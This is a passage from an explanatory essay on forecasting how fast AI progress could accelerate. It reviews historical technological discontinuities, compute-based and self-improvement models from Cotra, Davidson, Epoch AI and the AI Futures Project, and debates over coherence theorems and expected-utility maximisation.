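| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
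| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. The printing press had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production than on the number of books at any one date. Neither of the study's two AI records, for chess ratings and image labelling, contained a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

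Thirty-two per cent of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, and they treat their count as a loose upper bound. But they may have missed some jumps, since they examined only part of the history of certain trends. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8 per cent.

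Even forecasters who agree on the number of past jumps must decide whether to measure them per year or by their share of progress. Grace reports that, on average, a trend had one large, clear jump in a thousand years, which makes a jump in any particular decade look very unlikely. But those jumps also supplied about 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend. If AI is about to make a great deal of progress in a few years, a rate per year is the wrong guide, and the chance of crossing a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump would be closer to one in seven.

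### Where jumps occur

Fewer of the ten events were breakthroughs than one might expect. Some jumps happened because a steadily improving technology became able to compete for a record for the first time. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until 1919, when one could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles were a more extreme case. An unpowered missile must leave at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, while the fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list of record crossings flew at 288. Grace points out that anyone who had plotted the speed of rockets beside that of planes could have predicted the jump. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict a jump in one quantity by following a steady trend in another.

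Other jumps happened in quantities that few people were trying hard to increase. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles high, but they were small, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Germany seems to have built it mainly to frighten Parisians. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed faster by ship.

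This pattern extends beyond the ten events. AI Impacts separated "features", which are desirable but not the main point of a product, from measures closer to its purpose. Trends in features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the unclear ones, while the other trends averaged 0.7. Christiano's theory predicts a difference in this direction, because companies compete hardest over what customers want. But the researchers did not measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. Some jumps also matter a great deal, as those in nuclear weapons and the telegraph did.

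Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, which makes extrapolation harder. In fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record superconducting temperature, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow.

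AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the historical record to AI. It grants that feedback loops could speed up progress, but notes that such loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. It also disputes the idea that AGI would cause a jump because developers could run a vast number of copies as soon as they had trained one. People can copy any software, but a new audio player does not cause a jump, because every computer already has one that is slightly worse. Copying would magnify a jump that had some other cause. These are good reasons not to expect an explosion merely because one is possible. But the page relies on an "extremely low" base rate, and it did so when AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps. After the fuller count, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that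 common".

### Growth modes and small innovations

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about single AI projects from a much longer record. His 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes human economic history as a few long periods of steady growth with fairly quick changes between them. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Farming thus made growth more than 200 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another step of comparable size would cut the doubling time to weeks or a few months, which is roughly how Hanson arrived at his forecast in the 2008 debate.

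That forecast is bold, but Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky about who would produce the growth. The inventors of farming and the steam engine did not take over the world, because their neighbours copied them and supplied parts of the new economy. Hanson thinks AI will spread in the same way, since most progress, in software as elsewhere, comes from many small innovations, each useful in a few places. A very capable system would need a huge number of these innovations and a great deal of knowledge about the world. No single team could produce most of this, and a team that traded with others would do better than one that worked alone. One brilliant idea about how to design minds would therefore give its owner only a modest lead.

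The growth record is thin evidence for a new growth mode, since it contains only two changes that economists can measure even roughly. People also disagree about whether it contains separate modes at all. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single hyperbola, so the Industrial Revolution can be seen as part of a continuous trend or, on a scale of millennia, as a sudden explosion. If the trend is continuous, the next acceleration has already begun, whereas on Hanson's view of separate modes it could come with little warning.

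### How well base rates have worked

Kahneman's curriculum team is only one case, but Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, found the same error in many others. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten had cost more than planned. Railways ran over by an average of 45 per cent and roads by 20 per cent, and estimates had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg's remedy is to look up how far similar projects overran and raise the new estimate accordingly. The British government adopted a version of this for large transport schemes in 2004.

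For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Simple formulas that assumed recent rates of change would continue did better than the experts. This directly supports extending trends, which Flyvbjerg's work does not address. Tetlock later ran a team in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. His best forecasters typically began by asking how often events of a given kind happen, then adjusted for the details of the case. About an hour of training, which included advice on finding comparison classes, made ordinary participants roughly 10% more accurate.

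Together these results make a strong case against trusting a detailed story when a good record of similar cases is available. They are much less informative about AI. A new railway can be compared with hundreds of similar projects, and most of the tournament's questions were resolved within about a year. Neither Flyvbjerg nor Tetlock tested forecasts made decades ahead about something that had never happened, by people who could not agree on what it resembled.

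### Which class does AI belong to?

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem. The logician John Venn illustrated it in 1866 with a hypothetical case in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. These statistics can both be true, so an Englishman with tuberculosis can't tell from them whether he should go. He could at least look for figures on Englishmen with tuberculosis, whereas AI forecasters have no figures on past transitions to superhuman AI.

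The choice can matter a great deal, even within AI Impacts' own data. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI's score on a programming test will ever make a large jump. The score could count as a product feature, since customers want working software and care about scores only indirectly. Of the 16 product features in the study, 11 (69 per cent) had at least one jump of a hundred years or more. But the score could also count as a measure of performance, because customers are paying for programming. None of the study's six product trends of that kind had a large jump. Six is a small number, and the count for features includes unclear cases, but both classifications are reasonable and they lead to opposite forecasts.

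In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over which past cases AI should be compared with, a dispute Astral Codex Ten calls "reference class tennis". Christiano preferred chess programs, computers, ships, world output and the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while Yudkowsky preferred human evolution, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and nuclear weapons. When Christiano said that Yudkowsky was treating AI like a nuclear weapon and ignoring nearly every other technology, Yudkowsky replied that he could as easily point to the first aeroplane. Christiano thought that example supported his own view, because the Wright brothers' machine had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry with many competing firms. He added that researchers had looked at every example they could find, rather than picking out the smooth ones, and that almost none resembled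 what Yudkowsky expected of AI. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that no threshold of AI capability has special significance.

Each of these choices depends on a belief about causes. Christiano groups AI with computers and ships because he thinks competition and investment make progress smooth, and that AI will have plenty of both. Someone who thinks general intelligence depends on a few shared mechanisms will reasonably group AI with human evolution. Counting past cases can constrain such beliefs but can't replace them.

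Only AI Impacts' count is an outside view in Kokotajlo's strict sense, though people apply the phrase to all the evidence on Christiano's side, the kind of loose use Kokotajlo complains about. The forecast of world output extends a trend, and the argument from profit is a causal model of how investors behave, much as Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement is a causal model of how minds behave. Flyvbjerg's work on railways supports the count, and Tetlock's formulas support the trend over a few years. Neither supports the argument from profit, which has to be judged as economics.

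According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. His estimate is a judgement about how far the usual causes of smooth progress will apply to AI. It could not have come from AI Impacts' data, in which the share of trends with a large jump ranges from zero to 69 per cent depending on the class of trend.

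## Quantitative models that combine theory with measured trends

Christiano's one-in-three estimate was a judgement, and Yudkowsky never gave a value for k, the return on each round of self-improvement. Other forecasters have tried to calculate such numbers with semi-mechanistic models. They write the causes of AI progress as equations, as Yudkowsky had proposed, and fit the equations to measured trends where data are available. Most of these models estimate how far AI still has to go and how fast it will get there, taking into account the help that AI itself provides.

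### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of that year. She defined transformative AI as having at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody had built such a system, so she looked for comparisons, or "anchors", in biology. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so one anchor is the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. The largest anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, covers all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The anchors in between are based on the computing needed to train a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. That amount depends heavily on whether the network can learn from tasks that last seconds or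 needs tasks that last months.

Cotra weighted the anchors and projected when a developer could afford the training run. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required about every two and a half years, that a dollar would buy twice as much computing over a similar period, and that spending on the largest run would rise quickly to about $200 billion and then by only 3 per cent a year. Once spending growth slows, the largest affordable run, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold every four years. A requirement a thousand times larger therefore delays the date by only about twelve years, which is why such vague anchors could produce a usable forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

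Yudkowsky's dialogue against the method, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec predicting strong AI for 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computers use their resources so differently that forecasters can infer almost nothing about one from a figure for the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also points out that Cotra's proposal called for about ten trillion times as much computation as earlier forecasters had estimated from a single brain.

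Yudkowsky also did not accept her estimate as an upper bound. A new kind of algorithm could let AGI run on less computing power than she estimated, ignorance of how to build it could mean it takes more, and her method cannot show which effect is larger. He thinks people can predict that AGI will come eventually, but can almost never predict when a new technology will arrive until about two years beforehand.

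His objection is strong against the anchors but weaker against the rest of the model, in which growth in computing drives growth in ability. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scale and the AI boom, although it says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Later modellers kept her account of growth, and several also kept the anchors because they had nothing better.

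### Davidson's compute-centric model

Cotra's model left out the help that AI would give to AI research. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added it, and described the result as Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with quantitative predictions. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The main quantity in the model is

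effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

for the largest training run. Doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

Davidson's "effective FLOP gap" is how many times more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence for these figures is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap nearly 100,000. Data on people suggest that a brain 10 per cent larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically" from this, he gets a gap of only about 100.

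To estimate the speed, he projected how investment would grow once companies and governments recognized AI's potential, and how much progress each doubling of research spending would produce. He then modeled AI taking over a growing share of the work.

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment only, roughly calculated | 8 |
| Rising human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
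| AI automation as well | 5 |
| Ten thousand simulations with varying inputs (median) | 3 |

Automation makes such a difference because its effect grows faster than the share of tasks automated. If AI does a share x of the research, people can concentrate on the remainder, which multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − x). AI can also do far more of its own share than people used to, which raises this multiplier to at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³, given Davidson's guess about how much the unautomated tasks limit overall output. Automating half of research therefore speeds it up by a factor of two to eight, and automating three-quarters by a factor of four to 64.

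Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median date for full automation was 2043, and Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation. He agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but concluded that it could still be very fast.

The training requirement for AGI affects takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap, then by the loss from having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the median date moved to 2033. For a fixed training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because weaker systems start helping with the research earlier.

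### GATE and the world economy

The research group Epoch AI tried to derive how much people would invest, which Davidson had assumed. In its model *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

In the model, AI automates nothing new until effective compute passes a threshold. The share of tasks that AI can do then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100 per cent. With Davidson's figures, new automation would begin at 10^32 FLOP, cover half of the remaining tasks at 10^34 and finish at 10^36. The slope largely determines how sudden the change is. Developers can also use more compute when running a system instead of when training it. In one example from *GATE*, letting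 a system compute 100 times as long on a task has the same effect as making its training run ten times larger, though this substitution works only over a limited range.

Epoch AI found that investment in computing might exceed 10 per cent of world output, about fifty times its level at the time, and that economic growth could reach 2 to 20 times its recent average of 3 per cent a year. In the default scenario, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027, a figure that had the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an economics podcast, "practically falling out of our chairs". Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres.

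These figures result from the planner's certainty that AI will eventually do all the work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide. That certainty gives the planner a strong reason to invest quickly. Real investors are not certain, and an optional part of the model slows investment by making the planner uncertain too. Epoch AI warns that the outputs are conditional forecasts and do not represent its own expectations. They are best read as estimates of how much people would invest if they believed the theory.

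### When self-improvement accelerates

Davidson, Epoch AI and most later modellers use nearly the same equation for software progress, which they took from the economics of growth. Let A be software efficiency and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

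While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can add staff and equipment. After full automation the researchers are programs, and doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them. R then rises in proportion to A, so A can take its place in the equation:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates without any new chips; otherwise, if λ is smaller, progress slows. Researchers usually express the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns parameter. This ratio is useful because people can estimate it before automation happens. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

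Suppose that β is 1 and r is 1.2, so that λ is also 1.2. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4, the third 9.1, and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to

12 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 93 months

or about 7.7 years. If the first doubling takes three months, the series adds up to about two years. The length of that first doubling matters as much as r does, and it depends on how far AI has already sped up research by the time it takes over completely.

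Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips are a special case of this equation, with λ at 1 and, because nothing gets harder, β at 0. The equation also shows that r alone does not determine how long the series of doublings takes. If r is still 1.2 but λ is only 0.5, because the AI researchers duplicate much of one another's work, a series that starts with a 12-month doubling takes nearly 18 years.

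Automation can matter even if r is below 1. At r = 0.8, with β again at 1, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, so if the first takes 12 months, the tenth takes about three and a half years. But the switch from human to AI researchers could still make the first few doublings much quicker than any before them. Davidson (2026) likewise says in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would greatly speed up progress even if progress did not keep accelerating.

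No real process can complete infinitely many doublings. Any task requires some minimum of computing, so software efficiency has a ceiling, and *GATE* includes one for hardware as well. Training runs and experiments also take time, however clever the researchers are. In the 12-month example, the first ten doublings take 5.8 years and make software about a thousand times as efficient. All the remaining doublings fall in the last 1.9 years, when growth is fastest and the equation is least likely to hold.

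### Estimates of r

Davidson fitted his 2023 model to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research went with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He called his estimate of that spending shaky, and measurements of software progress varied a good deal. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the returns to research separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and the available data measure research effort and progress poorly.

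Davidson and Tom Houlden built a model around this uncertainty in 2025 for the research group Forethought. It covers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. The model has three inputs: r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6; the immediate speed-up when AI takes over the research, which ranges from 2 to 32 times; and the remaining distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

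The width of the range for r matters more than its middle, because the range includes values at which self-improvement would peter out and values at which it would accelerate explosively, and the historical record does not rule out either. Researchers can now address Yudkowsky's question about k by estimating r, but they cannot yet say with confidence whether r is above or below 1.

### Does compute hold research back?

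The derivation assumed that doubling the number of AI researchers would double research effort. But AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which require chips. If software improves within months while chip factories take years to build, each researcher will soon have less computing power. The largest dispute about the software explosion is probably over how much this would slow research.

Economists have two standard ways to describe it. Let L be research labour and K the computing available for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas form,

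R = L^α × K^(1−α)

extra labour always raises output, though by less and less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a value of about 0.55 for α (alpha). Researchers who worked three and a half times as fast would then double the pace of progress. This form has no ceiling, but it makes an explosion harder. With K fixed, R grows only as A^α, and the condition for acceleration becomes α × r > 1. If r comes from years in which labour and computing grew together, it would have to exceed 1.8. An r of 1.2 would shrink to 0.66.

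The stricter form treats labour and computing as complements, as a left shoe and a right shoe are:

R = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is negative. As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas form. When it is below zero, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The next table shows how much research output rises if computing stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

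| Assumption | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| Weak complements (ρ = −0.155) | 2.9 times | 6.7 times | 88 times |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The middle value of ρ is the AI Futures Project's median estimate. At ten times the labour, it gives almost the same result as Cobb-Douglas, so observing a moderate speed-up can rule out a very tight bottleneck without showing whether progress would reach a limit at larger speed-ups. Davidson likewise thinks the acceleration measured in late 2026 counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps, but leaves open whether computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

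Those who expect a bottleneck can also point out that some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs, which small experiments can't replace, however many are run. Those who doubt it reply that AI researchers with little computing power would adapt, and could choose better experiments or move to problems that need fewer of them. A fixed formula leaves out this adaptation, and past data may not reveal it, because human researchers have never outnumbered their chips as AI researchers might.

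### The AI Futures Project's models

The forecasts with the largest audience come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Kokotajlo leads. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They supported it with separate models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive and of the takeoff that would follow.

The dating model was based on time horizons rather than biology. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found that time horizons doubled at fairly regular intervals. The AI Futures Project extended this trend to the horizon it thought a superhuman coder would need. In some simulations the growth was exponential, and in others each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.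 With median settings, the projected arrival date for a superhuman coder was September 2028 under exponential growth and January 2027 under the faster growth.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal objected that the curve with shrinking doublings assumed its conclusion. Such a curve reaches infinity after ten times the length of its first doubling, wherever it starts. Suppose that AI can now do 15-minute tasks, that the target is tasks that take about four working years, which is 15 doublings away, and that the first doubling takes five months. An exponential curve reaches the target in 75 months, and the curve with shrinking doublings reaches it in 40. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, and could only do tasks lasting about a second, the exponential forecast would slip by 50 months but the shrinking-doublings forecast by only seven, so the second forecast depends little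 on measurements of how good AI is today.

Lifland and his colleagues defended the curve's shape by arguing that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must reach infinity at some finite date. They also corrected errors in the model and said that their forecasts had never relied on it alone. Lifland's own median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's. The argument about infinity is reasonable, but it does not establish that doubling times have already begun to shrink, or that each is 10 per cent shorter than the last. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that the horizon could also reach infinity through a sudden shift.

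The group released a new model in December 2025. It uses the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" will need, then simulates the automation of research. The model defines research effort as experiment output multiplied by "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. This effort improves software according to the equation derived above, and better software in turn improves coding and research taste.

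Takeoff depends most on how quickly taste improves. In the median case, one doubling of effective compute brings about 0.25 doublings of taste, while ideas become harder to find at a rate (β) of about 0.32. The ratio of the two, about 0.79, serves as r. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last. The earlier takeoff model behind *AI 2027* used values of r between 1.56 and 2.77. In the new model, successive doublings became faster in only 38 per cent of simulations, although growth in compute could still lead to superintelligence within several years in many of the others.

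With median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that delay came from a smaller estimated effect of early automation, because the old model had neglected diminishing returns to software research and a bug had exaggerated the help from AI along the way. Assuming slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing needed for experiments added about another. Changes to other settings accounted for the rest.

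The next revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), moved the forecast in the opposite direction. It reported that even the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that METR's estimates implied that November. The team kept the model's equations and ranges but discarded every simulated history that did not match the speed-up. In the remaining histories, the median date for AI that could replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September. The filtered forecast is consistent with the latest evidence, but it relies on combinations of settings that the team had thought unlikely three months earlier.

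### How much comes from data

The initial rate of progress in these models depends mostly on measurements, since there is some historical data on chip prices, spending, algorithmic efficiency and time horizons. The forecasts' end points, and how sharply their curves bend before then, depend on quantities that nobody has observed: the computing that AGI requires, the width of Davidson's gap, the time horizon of an automated coder, and the taste of an AI researcher. Davidson's two most influential inputs are both unobserved.

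A change in theory can change a forecast more than a year of new data can. Under Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating curve for time horizons with an exponential moves the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. The AI Futures Project has said that better modelling changed its views more in 2025 than new evidence did. The changes were improvements, and the team could explain each of them, which is harder to do for a change in intuition. But giving the median to the month makes the forecast look much more like a measurement than it is.

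Even the fitted values may change once AI automates research. Researchers estimate r from decades in which people did the research, then apply it to a period in which AI does, so Lucas's warning applies to these models too. Modeling the causes explicitly helps only if λ, β and ρ stay roughly the same after that change, and no one can test that with historical data.

The models also do little to resolve the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky over jumps, because they assume that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. Davidson estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that AI would jump by more than ten years' worth of progress around the human range. His model could not produce such a jump, so he accounted for it separately by adding about ten percentage points to his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year. Whether general intelligence brings such a jump depends on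 whether Yudkowsky's initial claims about minds are correct.

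## Whether coherence arguments deserve the confidence given to physical laws

Yudkowsky has often supported his claims about minds with coherence theorems, results in decision theory that seem to show that an agent must either maximize expected utility or lose out by its own standards. If they do show this, they apply to minds nobody has built, much as the laws of thermodynamics apply to engines nobody has built. A forecaster could then be confident about superhuman AI without having seen any.

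### Expected utility and the money pump

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. To value a gamble, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

Suppose an agent's utilities are 10 for a week by the sea, 6 for a week in the hills and 0 for a week at work. An even chance of the sea or work is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent chooses the hills. If the chance of the sea rises to 70 per cent, the gamble is worth 7 and the agent takes it.

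In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The options X, Y and Z can be certain outcomes or gambles.

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
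- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem does not imply that an agent will be worse off for breaking an axiom. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that it will. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for each swap to something it prefers.

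| Swap | Agent then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 100 |
| A for C | C | 99 |
| C for B | B | 98 |
| B for A | A | 97 |

The agent is back where it began, three units poorer. After 33 rounds it has one unit left. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what decision problem it faces. Otherwise it might have sensible preferences and lose only because of bad information.

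### From the theorem to a trained AI

The pump is a good argument against circular preferences. But a prediction about an AI that some company trains also depends on several further claims:

1. Breaking any of the four axioms, and not only transitivity, exposes an agent to losses.
2. Training, or the AI's own reflection, will remove the habits of choice that cause those losses.
3. The resulting utility function is about the state of the world, and not about the AI's own behaviour.
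4. All this happens early enough, or abruptly enough, to affect a forecast.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the claim about losses by checking what the usual citations prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and its later relatives connect axioms to expected utility but don't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, those for which some other policy is never worse and sometimes better. Its proof, however, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for the three axioms other than completeness also assume completeness.

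Completeness is harder to defend than it looks. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent swaps its egg for the album, and the trader then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. An agent that accepts ends up with its original egg and one dollar less. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Because the agent has already given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. It never preferred the trader's offer to the album, so refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences.

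The policy works if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Simpler policies can fail. An agent that swaps only for things it strictly prefers is safe from this trader. But suppose another trader offers the album for the egg, and would then offer the egg plus a dollar for the album. The agent refuses the first swap and misses a free dollar.

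Yudkowsky replied that a money pump and the complete class theorem together do make a coherence theorem. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him take its money. Thornley answered that the policy prevents this. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future, avoids dominated choices and still cannot be seen as maximizing expected utility. Thornley pointed to an agent with a preferential gap. Another critic thought such an agent was almost a maximizer. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps without suffering losses, and that one with many gaps may behave quite differently. But he granted that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well,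 might end up with something close to a maximizer.

Thornley is right about the theorems, since none of them rules out a capable agent with incomplete preferences. Yudkowsky's side has only a conjecture about which agents are likely to exist. It may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from what training does.

Training removes only the faults in an AI that hurt its performance during training. A model trained to write software is never offered a series of trades between holidays, so it could keep circular preferences about them indefinitely. Using the model in markets would create more pressure to correct such preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that if a model makes circular choices on a client's behalf, a counterparty could drain the client's money.

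In 2018, Rohin Shah objected to the claim about what the utility function covers. A robot that only twitches is maximizing expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The trader's victim in the table is also a maximizer if it values the swaps themselves. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the statement that an AI will maximize one rules out nothing. It becomes informative only if the function is about a fairly simple feature of the world, such as how much money or territory the AI controls. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting such a function are based on the kind of search that hard tasks require, not on the axioms.

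The axioms also do not include a date, an amount of computing or a rate of improvement. Even if every very capable AI had to satisfy them, its predecessors could have approached coherence over a decade or acquired it in a week.

### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what would count as evidence for such a general theory. Ngo asked for successful predictions made with it, perhaps in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much better evidence, since natural selection had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they had also gone to the moon. When Ngo asked again for predictions, Yudkowsky said that the theory's deep ones "are covered by shallow predictions that people made earlier". For example, people want some things more than others and do what they think will get them what they want. If a regulation blocks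 one way of making money, they look for another. Yudkowsky thought nobody gave the theory credit for these predictions because everybody already knew them. He compared Ngo to someone who won't count sexual pleasure as evidence for evolutionary psychology because it is common sense that people enjoy sex.

Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that predictions made in advance are almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places. For example, probability theory had produced many new results through the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed to him too easy and hardly relevant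 to what goes on inside an AGI.

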